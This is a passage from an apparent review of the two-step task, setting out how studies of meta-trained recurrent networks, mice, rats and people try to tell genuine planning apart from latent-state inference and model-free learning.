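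The failure of the model-based family is good evidence that the networks hold a single belief about both states, but it doesn't show how they get from that belief to an action. As the previous section showed, a planner that looks ahead from p can make exactly the same choices as a latent-state player, so the family would have matched the networks equally well if it had included such a planner. The family must therefore have learned the state values differently, most likely by running averages.

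More training brought the networks' dynamics closer to the latent-state form. This fits the idea that training pushes a network toward the best use of the evidence.

Ji-An and Mattar reported these results in a poster abstract for COSYNE 2022, a computational neuroscience conference. The abstract does not give the number of networks, the odds in the task or the differences in fit, so it is hard to judge how uniform the result was. The geometric analysis is also correlational. A stronger test would be to shift the activity along one of the curves and check whether the network's choice changed as predicted.

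### Other tasks with a hidden state

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), who compared the networks with rats, did a similar analysis of the simulated monkey task, in which the rewarded target switches without warning. They plotted the network's activity along the two directions in which it varied most. The activity clustered by which target was currently rewarded and, later in each trial, also by the action taken. After a single trial that revealed a switch, the activity at the start of the next trial had moved to the other cluster.

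In a bandit task with stable and volatile periods, about 37% of the network's units differed significantly in activity between the two kinds of period, under a strict test applied to each unit separately. No rule in the training program required the network to represent volatility, but a network that has to adjust its learning rate can use the information.

In both tasks, the network's activity reflects a hidden fact that matters for reward, the kind of fact a latent-state strategy uses. But neither task requires look-ahead, because the targets in the monkey task appear one at a time and each arm of the bandit gives its reward directly.

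### What the 2018 controls exclude

Wang and colleagues stated in 2018 that the effects of earlier trials on the rats' choices rule out "an alternative, model-free mechanism". The networks' choices showed the same effects. Whether the statement is correct depends on the mechanism. The effects last for several trials, which rules out the reward-as-cue strategy, and they depend on the transition, which rules out a standard learner with stored action values.

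Their comparison of prediction errors also rules out the standard learner. As a check, they put the errors of the model-free learner and the planner into the same regression instead of first removing one from the other, and the result held. But look-ahead and a fixed rule applied to p can give identical errors, so no regression of this kind can separate them.

The table sets out what each kind of evidence can exclude in a network trained on fixed transitions:

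| Possible strategy | Effects of earlier trials | Prediction errors | Action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Excluded | Excluded | Worse fit |
| Reward-as-cue | Excluded | Not compared | Worse fit |
| Planner with running averages | Possible | Not compared | Inconsistent on individual trials |
| Fixed rule applied to p | Possible | Possible | Consistent |
| Look-ahead from p | Possible | Possible | Consistent, given the same choice rule |

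The 2018 analyses and Ji-An and Mattar's fits together leave the last two rows.

### Why training produces a belief

A general theory explains why a network would come to track p. Training adjusts the network to do well on average over many tasks drawn from a distribution. In the 2016 version of the two-step task, the better state was fixed within each episode. State *a* is the better one in about nine in ten of the training episodes that begin with a reward in *a*. After that opening, the network cannot distinguish these episodes from the other tenth, so its best response is the one that earns the most reward on average over all of them. A player that used Bayes' rule to calculate p = 0.9 would choose the same response.

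The same argument applies to every history the network can encounter. A policy that earns the most reward on average is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that it makes the best use of the information in the history about the current task. The program never has to calculate a probability, because the training episodes contain each possibility in the right proportion.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this theory on tasks whose exact optimum is known. Ten were prediction tasks, such as estimating the bias of a coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Different training runs of the same network varied at first but converged on the same behavior.

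Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the network and the Bayesian agent, because matching behavior does not establish that the two work alike inside. For the coin task, a Bayesian agent only has to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. The researchers trained one small network to translate the recurrent network's activity into the Bayesian agent's state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. A good translation has to produce the right state after each input and lead to the same output.

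Translation from the recurrent network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but translation in the opposite direction sometimes gave noticeably different outputs. This is probably because the recurrent network stores more information than the task requires. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are equal, while the recurrent network may be in two different states. Nothing in the training penalizes unnecessary memory. The four separate groups that Ji-An and Mattar found in the two-step task would be an example of this.

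If a researcher can read p from a network's activity, that is weak evidence that the network uses p. In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could translate even untrained networks' activity fairly accurately into the Bayesian agent's state. They suspect that a large random network responds to almost every history with a different pattern of activity, so a flexible enough translator can recover any summary of that history. The evidence is stronger if p cannot be read from the untrained network in the same way, or if changing the activity changes the choice.

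The theory applies only to a network that is large enough to represent the optimal policy and has been trained until it reaches that policy. Mikulik and colleagues chose simple tasks partly because the optimum can rarely be computed in harder ones. They did not test the two-step task, although its optimum is easy to compute because a player needs to remember only p.

### Model-free learning over beliefs

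*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) describes meta-reinforcement learning as ordinary reinforcement learning in a *partially observable* environment, where the agent sees only part of the true state. The hidden part is which task it currently faces. Such an agent can keep a *belief state*, a probability for each possible task, and learn which actions work best for each belief. On this view, the recurrent units maintain the belief, and the output layer is a policy, trained by model-free learning, that chooses actions based on that belief.

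Researchers tested the idea with an agent whose activity they erased at the start of every attempt, so that it could not carry memories from one attempt to the next. After the first attempt, they told it which task it was in. If the ordinary network uses its memory only to identify the task, the two agents should behave alike.

In one test, each of the two agents chose between two arms ten times, and only one arm ever gave a reward. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then always chose the arm that gave rewards, for an average of 9.5 rewards out of 10. In the other test, a goal lay at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it the first time and went straight to it the second time.

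The match shows that knowing the task is enough to produce the ordinary network's behavior, but not that the network's activity has the form of a belief. One pull reveals the rewarded arm with certainty, so neither agent had to act on a graded probability such as 0.72, which the two-step task requires constantly.

Alver and Precup also apply their view to the 2016 two-step result. They argue that model-based behavior is to be expected, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly has to model the environment's state transitions and rewards. This is true in general, but the update for the two-step task shows that an agent doesn't have to model the part that matters for planning.

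Suppose that the player chooses A, reaches *b* by a rare transition and finds a reward there. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis is proportional to

old belief × P(reaching *b* | A) × P(reward in *b* | hypothesis)

With the 2016 odds and an initial belief of 0.5, the products are 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125 if *a* is the better state and 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.1125 if *b* is. The probability that *a* is better is then 0.0125 / 0.125 = 0.1. If the transition had been common, 0.75 would replace 0.25 in both products and the answer would still be 0.1, because the chance that A leads to *b* is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out.

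A network can therefore have perfectly accurate beliefs without representing where its actions lead. In the 2018 design it has to allow for one kind of transition, the 2.5% chance that the better state switches, but this chance is the same whatever the player does, so modeling it is not planning in the strict sense. Alver and Precup's account explains the network's behavior well, but it supports interpreting the network as a model-free learner whose inputs include a belief.

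### Networks that also learn to predict

In the networks described so far, reward is the only training signal. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tests whether learning to predict gives a network cleaner beliefs. The agent has a recurrent network that compresses its history into a narrow layer, the *bottleneck*. Two other networks use the bottleneck to predict the next observation and the next reward, and the errors in these predictions train the recurrent network. Model-free reward learning trains only a separate policy network, which also takes the bottleneck as input.

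Kuo and colleagues compared this agent with a standard meta-trained network that had the same size and bottleneck but no prediction networks. They used six kinds of task, including bandits whose payout odds change, and compared internal states using Mikulik and colleagues' translation method.

On most tasks both agents earned close to the maximum reward, but the bottleneck states of the agent trained to predict could be mapped more accurately to and from the Bayes-optimal beliefs. The standard agent also had a bottleneck, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. The recurrent layers of both agents contained more information than the minimal belief.

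The agents also behaved differently on two harder tasks. In the Tiger task, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. It gains 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 100 for finding the tiger. It can give up one point to listen for the tiger, but the sounds are unreliable. When the tiger also moved between doors and the sounds were least reliable, only the agent trained to predict came close to the best possible score.

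In the other task, one of ten arms gave 5 points and the rest gave 1. An eleventh arm gave a small reward that identified the good arm, such as 0.3 if it was the third. The standard network learned to pull the informative arm first but did not use the information consistently, while the agent trained to predict did.

Clean beliefs also helped when conditions changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a moving-tiger task in which listening was 70% accurate, then tested them at 80% without more training. The agent trained to predict scored −15.9 on average, and the standard network scored −25.6. Training the recurrent part on the reward signal as well did not improve the beliefs.

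The six tasks did not include the two-step task. To predict what follows action A in that task, an agent of this design would have to learn that *a* appears 80% of the time. Its prediction networks would then contain the transition probabilities that a planner needs. But the agent would still not be planning, because its policy network takes only the belief as input and does not use the predictions to choose an action. To look ahead, the agent would need another part that uses the predictions when it chooses.

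### Finding a strategy without naming it first

Ji-An and Mattar's four families could only identify a strategy already on the list. In work published in 2025, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar instead fitted very small recurrent networks, which they call tiny recurrent networks, directly to a subject's choices and then studied the fitted networks. The subject can be an animal, a person or a larger artificial network.

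The tiny network learns to predict what the subject will do next from the subject's past actions, states and rewards, whereas a network in meta-reinforcement learning learns to earn reward. Because the tiny network has only one or two units, its whole memory is one or two numbers, and a researcher can plot how every possible event changes it.

The number of units needed is informative in itself. In the reduced two-step task, the strategies differ in how much they have to remember and in how an outcome affects the player's preference between A and B:

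| Strategy | What it carries from trial to trial | Effect of a new outcome on the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-as-cue | How the last trial ended | Sets it to a fixed level, whatever it was before |
| Latent-state | One number, p | Moves it up or down, and by less as p nears its limit |
| Planner with running averages | Two numbers, V(*a*) and V(*b*) | Depends on the earlier value of the state visited |
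| Model-free learner with λ = 1 | Two numbers, Q(A) and Q(B) | Depends on the earlier value of the action taken |

For example, a planner with values of 0.5 for both states has no preference, and neither does one with values of 0.9 for both. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward in *a* raises V(*a*) by 0.25 in the first case but only by 0.05 in the second. A single number for the current preference cannot distinguish the two cases, so a one-unit network would predict this planner's choices imperfectly. The network could predict a latent-state player's choices exactly, because that player's next choice depends only on its p.

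The method could also reveal a strategy that nobody had proposed, such as one that learns from rewards but hardly at all from their absence. Such a strategy would appear in the plot as an unexpected curve. Like any analysis of choices, though, the method cannot distinguish a fixed rule applied to p from look-ahead based on p, because both produce the same choices from that single number.

### When the transitions change

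These two strategies separate when the transition odds vary. Suppose that A leads mainly to *a* in some periods and mainly to *b* in others, with no signal to mark the change. Let q be the player's probability that A currently leads mainly to *a*. With the 2018 odds, the difference in expected reward between the actions becomes

Q(A) − Q(B) = 0.48 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

If p and q are both 0.9, A is better by about 0.31. If q falls to 0.1 while p stays at 0.9, B is better by the same amount. If q is 0.5, knowing which state gives more reward does not help, because the player doesn't know how to get there.

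The network now has to track two beliefs and update them from different evidence. The outcome in a second-step state changes p, and arriving in that state changes q. Reaching *a* after A, or *b* after B, multiplies the odds in favor of q by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the other two combinations divide them by 4. Updating q therefore requires knowing the last action, which did not matter for p. If a researcher repeated Ji-An and Mattar's analysis on such a network, they should find that its activity also depends on which action preceded the second-step state.

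A network that combines q with p in this way satisfies much of the strict definition of planning, since q is a prediction about where an action leads. But with only two transition patterns and two reward patterns, the network could instead learn four separate rules, one for each combination. One way to detect this is to leave one combination out of training, such as the episodes in which *b* is the better state and A leads to it. A network that had learned to look ahead should still choose A in those episodes, whereas a network that had memorized rules would have no rule for them.

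Making the task larger has a similar effect. With five actions, each leading mainly to a different one of five states, there would be 120 possible arrangements. Any of the five states could be the best one, which makes 600 combinations. A single look-ahead calculation covers all of them, so training would favor it over a long list of rules.

Wang and colleagues used a variation of this kind in another of their 2018 simulations, where a network had to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures gave a reward. To check that the network was not using a simpler strategy, they trained the same model on a version in which the unrewarded picture changed on every trial, and it performed just as well. In their two-step simulation, the transition odds were the same in all episodes.

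Moskovitz and colleagues trained their agent on transitions that reversed, but a cue marked each reversal, so the agent did not have to infer q. They showed how control was divided between the agent's default and control networks, but did not identify a representation of where each action leads.

In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues use meta-learning to train a recurrent network directly to select its own computations, balancing the benefit of more computation against the resources it uses. In tasks that require planning several steps ahead, the network reproduced important features of human planning and matched patterns in human brain activity associated with simulating steps one by one. Because the model learns from the results of its own internal operations, it can gain information between actions without a new observation. The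 networks of 2016 and 2018 had no separate stage for such operations, and the fixed transitions created no need for one.

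## Telling planning from its imitations in animals and people

Researchers can freeze a network's weights and read the exact probability of each of its choices, but they can do neither with an animal. Even those probabilities would not be enough to tell a planner from a latent-state player on a task with fixed transitions, because the two can choose identically. Experimenters have therefore changed the task so that the two choose differently, interfered with the brain during the task, and varied what people know about the rules.

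### Reversing the transitions

A rule such as "after a reward on the left, choose the top port" works only while the top port usually leads to the left, so it fails in some periods if the experimenter swaps the transitions from time to time. Suppose the chance of a common transition and the chance of reward on the better side are both 0.8, and a reward-as-cue player has learned the rule that suits one arrangement. It earns a reward on about 61% of trials under that arrangement and about 39% after a swap. If the two arrangements are equally frequent, the average is 50%, the same as choosing at random, so reward learning does not favor the rule. A latent-state player with one fixed response to each reward state has the same problem. A planner can adapt by revising only its estimate of where each action leads.

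In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues built a mouse task on this principle. The mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, then into a lit port on the left or right. One side gave water with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, or both gave it with probability 0.4. Blocks averaged about 64 trials, and the reward probabilities or the transitions from the first port to the lit port could change between blocks. Seventeen mice performed an average of 576 trials a day, and the analysis covered 230,237 trials from the fourth week of training onward.

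The mice adapted to the changes, but slowly. At the end of a block with a better option, they chose it on 68% of trials. They adapted somewhat faster after a swap of the transitions (a time constant of 17.6 trials) than after a swap of the reward odds (22.7 trials, p = 0.009). These two changes are equivalent for a learner that credits each outcome only to the first action, since both lower one port's chance of leading to water from 0.68 to 0.32 and raise the other's. The difference suggests that the mice kept separate values for the left and right sides, which stay correct when only the transitions swap. But a model-free learner with λ below 1 also stores such values, so the difference in speed is not by itself a sign of planning.

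Rewards and common transitions each made the mice more likely to repeat their choice, but the transition-outcome interaction, the usual sign of planning, was close to zero (p = 0.79). As in the 2015 simulations, having to learn the transitions weakens a planner's interaction. It also makes common transitions reinforcing, because each one confirms that the chosen port leads to the planner's goal. When Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues simulated a planner with settings fitted to the mice, it showed large effects of reward and transition and a smaller interaction. A simulated model-free learner showed a large effect of reward and little else. The mice responded to transitions like the planner but lacked an interaction, like the model-free learner. The model that fitted them best mixed the two strategies and added several features that researchers rarely include, such as forgetting the values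 of options not taken and a tendency, lasting many trials, to repeat choices.

### Looking for the prediction in the brain

Reversing the transitions also lets researchers look for the prediction itself in neural activity. If the transitions never change, "the mouse chose the top port" and "the mouse expects to go left" always occur together, so recordings can't distinguish them. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues recorded from neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain. Before the mouse chose, activity there began to reflect which transitions currently held and which side the coming choice would probably lead to. After the transition, it reflected whether that transition had been common or rare.

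The neurons did not represent the reward odds before the choice, which makes it less likely that their signal for the expected side was really a signal for the side with the better odds. The two are easy to confuse because a mouse that chooses well usually heads for that side. The sample is small, since only five sessions from three mice, with 589 neurons, included enough trials under both sets of transitions.

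The researchers then silenced the region in 11 mice with a light-sensitive protein. On one trial in six, the light came on when the mouse learned the outcome and stayed on until its next choice. Twelve control mice received the light without the protein. Silencing reduced the effect of the last transition on the next choice (p = 0.007) but did not significantly change the effect of the reward (p = 0.94). The more a mouse relied on planning according to the fitted model, the more silencing weakened its response to transitions (r = −0.91). In a simpler task, where the two ports gave rewards directly and the odds of reward sometimes reversed, silencing had only a slight effect.

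This is better evidence of planning than an interaction in the choices, because the mice used information about where their actions led and a specific brain region contributed to that use. The region was silenced for the whole interval from outcome to choice, so it is unclear whether the region matters for learning from the last transition or for predicting the next one. Like a network, a mouse could also memorize the better port for each of the four combinations of transitions and reward odds. But the neurons signaled the expected side in advance, which counts against this, because a mouse with memorized answers would not need to predict where it was going.

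Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues also trained mice on a version with fixed transitions, and the behavior was radically different. These mice adapted much faster when the reward odds reversed. They showed a strong transition-outcome interaction and no general effect of reward, much like the networks of 2016 and 2018. The researchers offer three explanations:

- The mice plan in both versions, and planning has much more influence when the transitions are fixed. The difficulty is that a planner copes about as easily with changed transitions as with changed rewards, so it is unclear why its influence should differ so much.
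- With fixed transitions, the mice infer the latent state and apply a habit to it.
- With fixed transitions, the mice use a successor representation, which adjusts quickly to new rewards but not to new transitions.

They did not decide between these three explanations. Under two of them, the mice that look most like planners are the ones that aren't planning, so any study that uses fixed transitions risks mistaking another strategy for planning.

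### Silencing the hippocampus in rats

The rats whose choices resembled those of the 2018 networks came from one such study, *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2017). It presented its task as the first for animals to yield many trials of planned behavior in a session. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, a later rat study with the same kind of task, describes the design. The rat chose between two ports, which led to two outcome ports as in the reduced two-step task. All transition and reward probabilities were 80 or 20%. The transition probabilities stayed the same for each rat, while the reward probabilities reversed at unpredictable intervals.

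Researchers temporarily silenced neurons in rats with the drug muscimol and fitted the rats' choices with models like those used for people. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that silencing either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, reduced the rats' use of model-based learning.

An experiment like this shows that a brain region contributes to a pattern of choices, which a brain scan cannot do. It does not show that the pattern comes from planning, and when the transitions are fixed, the pattern is weak evidence of planning. Any player that responds to where rewards occur has to remember recent outcomes together with their locations. If the drug disrupts that memory, it will reduce the transition-outcome interaction in both a planner and a latent-state player. Hippocampal damage has also had negligible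 effects on rats in outcome devaluation tests, which suggests that rats in the two-step task may need the hippocampus for something other than predicting what an action leads to.

A reduced planning score can have causes other than impaired look-ahead, as a later study of the orbitofrontal cortex illustrates. In the rat task, a planner learns the values of the two outcome ports but chooses between two other ports, so learning and choosing draw on different values. The study concluded that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex drive learning rather than choice. Silencing that region can therefore make a rat look less like a planner without impairing any look-ahead, because the rat has worse information about the outcome ports. Repeating the hippocampal experiment with reversing transitions would be more informative, because silencing a region needed for look-ahead should then change how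 the rat responds to transitions as well as rewards.

### What dopamine reveals about the latent state

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, kept the transitions fixed and looked for signs of the latent-state strategy in dopamine signals. Eighteen mice chose between left and right ports, then went to a port above or below the center, where they could receive water. Each choice led to its more common water port with probability 0.8. In some blocks of trials, one water port gave water with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and in other blocks both gave it with probability 0.5. The mice trained for four to six weeks, and the data covered 181,323 trials.

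A reward after a common transition made the mice more likely to repeat their choice, and a reward after a rare one made them more likely to switch. When they got no reward, the type of transition made little difference to how likely they were to repeat the choice. Neither a standard planner nor a standard latent-state player behaves like this, because both learn as much from a missing reward as from a reward. Standard model-free learning did not match the mice either.

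The researchers therefore adjusted both of the closer models. They gave the planner different learning rates for good and bad surprises and made it gradually forget the value of the unvisited port. They had the latent-state player treat a missing reward as the same event at either port. A miss is then about equally likely whichever port is better, so it hardly changes the player's estimate p, whereas a reward at a particular port still does. Both adjusted models reproduced the choices closely. The researchers could not determine which strategy the mice used, either by comparing the fits or by using a model that mixed the two.

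The two models make different predictions about the port the mouse did not visit. Suppose a mouse starts out undecided and then finds water at the upper port. The planner raises its value for the upper port and learns nothing about the lower one. For the latent-state player, the chance that the upper port is better rises to 0.8, so the expected reward at the lower port falls from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the mouse is a latent-state player and reaches the lower port on the next trial, its dopamine response should therefore be weaker than usual.

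Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used implanted optical fibers to measure dopamine activity in the midbrain and two parts of the striatum in mice. A reward at one port reduced the dopamine response when the mouse reached the other port on the next trial. The mice therefore seem to have kept a single belief about both ports, as the networks in Ji-An and Mattar's analysis did.

This evidence can show whether the mice learn the two ports' values independently or infer them together. It does not show whether they look ahead or follow a fixed rule, since both can start from the inferred belief. The mice's dopamine was also higher when they chose the action that commonly led to the port where they had just been rewarded. Looking ahead would produce this, but so would a stored value for each action at each level of p.

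### Stimulating dopamine neurons

On the standard account, a reward changes the next choice because the dopamine it releases strengthens or weakens an action. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues tested this by activating dopamine neurons directly with light, on a quarter of the trials, in seven mice whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein. Five mice without it served as controls. In a separate test, the seven mice poked a port more often than controls when this triggered the stimulation, so the stimulation was strong enough to be rewarding. In the two-step task, its effect depended on when it came:

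| Time of stimulation | Effect on repeating the first choice | Effect on the wait before the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the first choice | More likely (p = 0.008) | No reliable change (p = 0.74) |
| At the outcome | No reliable change (p = 0.17) | Shorter (p = 0.006) |

If dopamine at the outcome worked like a reward, stimulation should have encouraged the mice to repeat the choice after a common transition and switch after a rare one. This didn't happen either (p = 0.72). A missing effect can mean too little data, so the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. It was 0.048, so the data were about 20 times more likely if the stimulation had no effect than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the dopamine neurons in seven other mice had no effect on their choices either, although in a simpler task the same inhibition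 discouraged mice from repeating an action they had just taken.

These results make it very unlikely that trial-by-trial dopamine signals caused the mice to adjust their choices after rewards. The mice seem to have used rewards as information about which port was currently better. The results apply to experienced mice and to dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, one of the midbrain regions that produce dopamine. They do not show how the mice learned the task over the preceding weeks, when dopamine may have mattered a great deal.

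### Cortex that predicts, basal ganglia that learn from reward

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model to show how dopamine activity can resemble a prediction error even though stimulating dopamine at the outcome does not affect the next choice. One part, a recurrent network, represents the prefrontal cortex and learns to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. The other, a simple feedforward network, represents the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. It receives the recurrent network's activity and the current observation, and uses model-free reward learning to learn the values of states and which action to take. The researchers held all weights constant when they tested the trained model.

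To predict whether water will follow a poke at the upper port, the recurrent network has to remember which port has been giving water. Its activity carried this information through the whole trial, including the moment of choice, when the next observation does not depend on which port has been giving water. The feedforward network could then learn which choice to make for each pattern of activity. This produced a strong transition-outcome interaction without look-ahead, because the recurrent network predicts the next observation only after an action has been chosen, and the prediction is used only to train its weights.

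When the researchers blanked the recurrent network's input on unrewarded steps, the model also showed the mice's weak response to missing rewards. A reward at one port raised the value of that port and lowered the value of the other. As in the mice, simulated stimulation after the first choice made the model more likely to repeat that choice, but stimulation at the outcome did not affect the next choice. This is because a prediction error strengthens the action just taken in the state where the agent took it. After the first choice, that action is "left" or "right" at the choice point, which comes up again on the next trial. At the outcome, the action is a poke into the only lit port, and strengthening it does not change whether the agent goes left or right.

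The model's agreement with the mice is encouraging because the researchers did not build the latent state into it. But they chose the blanked input to reproduce the weak response to missing rewards, so the match on that point does not independently support the model.

This division of labor is close to that of Kuo and colleagues' artificial agent, in which prediction trains the memory and reward trains the policy. By contrast, in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's 2018 theory, dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex and its partners as a single recurrent network. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues note that in both accounts, slow changes in connections shape a network whose activity then adapts quickly. In the 2018 account, the cortex holds information about the latent state because doing so earned reward, whereas in the 2024 account it holds this information because it helps predict what comes next, and would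 hold it even if the animal had no use for it.

Stimulating dopamine in a trained mouse is a poor way to distinguish the two theories. Both assume that dopamine changes connections only slightly on each trial, so a single pulse should not disturb how the cortex already responds to a reward. Interfering with dopamine during training would be more revealing. The 2018 theory predicts that model-based behavior would fail to develop. In the 2024 model, the animal would also choose badly, because its basal ganglia would not learn which action to take, but its cortex should still learn to track which port is better. Recording from that animal's cortex would show which theory is closer to the truth.

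### Planners with the wrong model

In people, the problem has mostly been that planning can look like model-free learning. Since 2011, studies have usually found that people mix the two. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argued in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that much of the model-free part is an illusion. A person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can make the same choices as someone who mixes the two strategies.

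Suppose a participant in the original task knows where each first-step symbol usually leads, but also believes that some symbols are lucky and raise the chance of a coin wherever they lead. All values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and each outcome moves a symbol's luck up or down by 0.05. The participant chooses A, a rare transition leads to *b*, and a coin follows. Look-ahead gives A a value of 0.575 and B a value of 0.675. Luck raises A to 0.625, so the participant still leans toward B, but by 0.05 instead of 0.10. If the transition is common instead, look-ahead favors A by 0.10, and luck widens the gap to 0.15. The coin therefore encourages repeating A after a common transition more than it encourages switching to B after a rare one. Averaged over the two transitions, a coin makes repetition more likely, which researchers would read as model-free learning.

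Feher da Silva and Hare reported that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways. When participants received more detailed instructions, their choices were mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women with posttraumatic stress disorder* reused these instructions and describes how they work. A story about magic carpets gives a reason for every element of the task, including the rare transitions. Participants in that study then took a seven-question quiz and played 25 practice trials.

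The mixture model was also a poor fit to the data it was built to explain. In an earlier poster, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) found a substantial mismatch between people's choices and those the best-fitting mixture predicted from the four previous trials. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a summary of their 2020 work, describes reanalyses of published data that support the same conclusion. A weight w of 0.4 from such a model may therefore reflect how well a person understood the instructions as much as how they make decisions.

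The argument removes evidence for model-free learning, but it is weaker evidence for look-ahead. Someone who understands the story could work out once that they should choose the blue symbol after finding a coin in the pink state, then follow that rule for the rest of the session. Instructed participants would make the same choices whether they followed such a rule or looked ahead on every trial.

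### Learning without instructions

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, told participants almost nothing about the task. Participants saw four circles on a screen and had to find out what the arrow keys did, where each choice led and what earned rewards. They used a version of the reduced task, with one action in each second-step state, and played four sessions of 300 trials in one day.

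In the first session, the choices of 67 healthy volunteers depended strongly on the last outcome. The transition had no reliable effect, alone or in combination with the outcome. The interaction between transition and outcome grew with practice, but by the third session a model with a planning component fitted significantly better than a purely model-free one for only ten volunteers. The researchers then explained the task to 41 of those who were not yet planning by this test, and 21 of them met the test in the next session. In a comparison group that received no explanation, one of 16 did.

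Even in the first session, people pressed the second key faster after a common transition (399 milliseconds on average) than after a rare one (514 milliseconds). Their movements anticipated where their choices led before their choices took any account of it. A person can thus predict the next state without using that prediction to choose, and only using it to choose counts as planning under the strict definition.

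Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested the explanation that Feher da Silva and Hare favor. They simulated three kinds of planner with false beliefs about the task, and all three fitted the uninstructed choices worse than the traditional models did. This is evidence against those particular misunderstandings, though people can misunderstand a task in many ways. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. People with no instructions start without a model of the task to plan with, so they may well rely on simple reinforcement at first, while people with thorough instructions have little need for it. Most earlier experiments gave an intermediate amount of instruction.

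A version with reversing transitions was too complex for most of the 42 healthy volunteers who tried it, and explaining the structure did not help them plan. Reversing the transitions works best against fixed rules in mice, but it is therefore hard to use with people, at least in a single day without prior instruction, whereas the mice in the 2021 study had three weeks.

The study included 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 49 with mood or anxiety disorders. Those with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned less about the structure from experience than healthy volunteers, but benefited about as much from having it explained. Earlier studies had reported that people with the disorder plan less. If they mainly have trouble discovering the structure, their low planning scores do not show that they can't plan.

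Practice alone seems to change people less than instruction does. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training people on the task did little to shift them toward either strategy. For rats, by contrast, *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* suggests long training as one reason their choices show so little model-free influence. The two species are hard to compare because rats get thousands of trials and no explanation, while people usually get an explanation and a couple of hundred trials.

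### Action sequences

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed another way planning could look like habit. People often perform a series of movements as a unit, as when they tie their shoelaces. In the original two-step task, a planner could choose among the two first-step actions on their own and four sequences that also fix the second-step action. Someone who commits to "left, then left" carries it out whichever state comes up in between.

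Suppose this person chooses "left, then left", passes through the unexpected state and finds a coin. If they pay attention only to how the sequence ended, they learn that "left, then left" led to a coin and choose it again. They therefore repeat the first action whether the transition was common or rare. Researchers attribute this general effect of reward to model-free learning, although the person chose by predicting the result of each sequence.

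Morris and Cushman showed that this explanation depends on having only two possible outcomes. When the outcome is either a coin or nothing, a person can treat the task as having two end states and learn how likely each sequence is to reach the good one. They replaced the coin with a score from −5 to 5. Treating each score as an end state would require eleven end states and 44 changing probabilities, so it is simpler to think of each second-step option as a place whose value changes. A person who plans sequences in this way and wins points after a rare transition learns that the place where they won has become more valuable, and then favors the first action that usually leads there. In simulations, the sequence planner showed the reward effect with coins but not with scores.

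In two experiments with the new design, people still showed the reward effect and also showed signs of choosing whole sequences. Morris and Cushman concluded that people use both model-free learning and whole sequences. The experiments give good reason to reject the claim that sequences explain all apparently model-free choice. They are weaker evidence for model-free learning itself, because a planner who believes in lucky symbols would also show the reward effect with scores.

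### Whether the two-way division is at fault

Because model-free and model-based learning can each look like the other, some researchers think the categories are the problem. Feher da Silva and Hare argue that people form a wide variety of models of a task and that a simple choice between model-free and model-based cannot explain their behavior. The lucky symbol example supports them. Participants update the symbol's luck with almost the same arithmetic as a model-free value, and the update is part of a model of the world only because of how they understand it.

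Several other findings don't fit neatly into either the model-based or the model-free category. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) read people's difficulty with changed transitions as a sign of the successor representation, which they describe as a more cognitive kind of habit. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* argues that people use knowledge of a task to work out, after the fact, which action deserves credit for a reward, so the supposedly separate systems work together. The mice of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues apparently inferred a hidden fact about the world, which sounds model-based, and may have responded to it with stored habits, which sounds model-free. Describing such an animal as 60% model-based would capture neither the inference nor the habits.

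Even textbook model-free learning involves some prediction. Morris and Cushman point out that Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, uses its estimates for the next state when it updates the value of the last action. They regard the distinction between model-free and model-based learning as a spectrum with clearly different ends.

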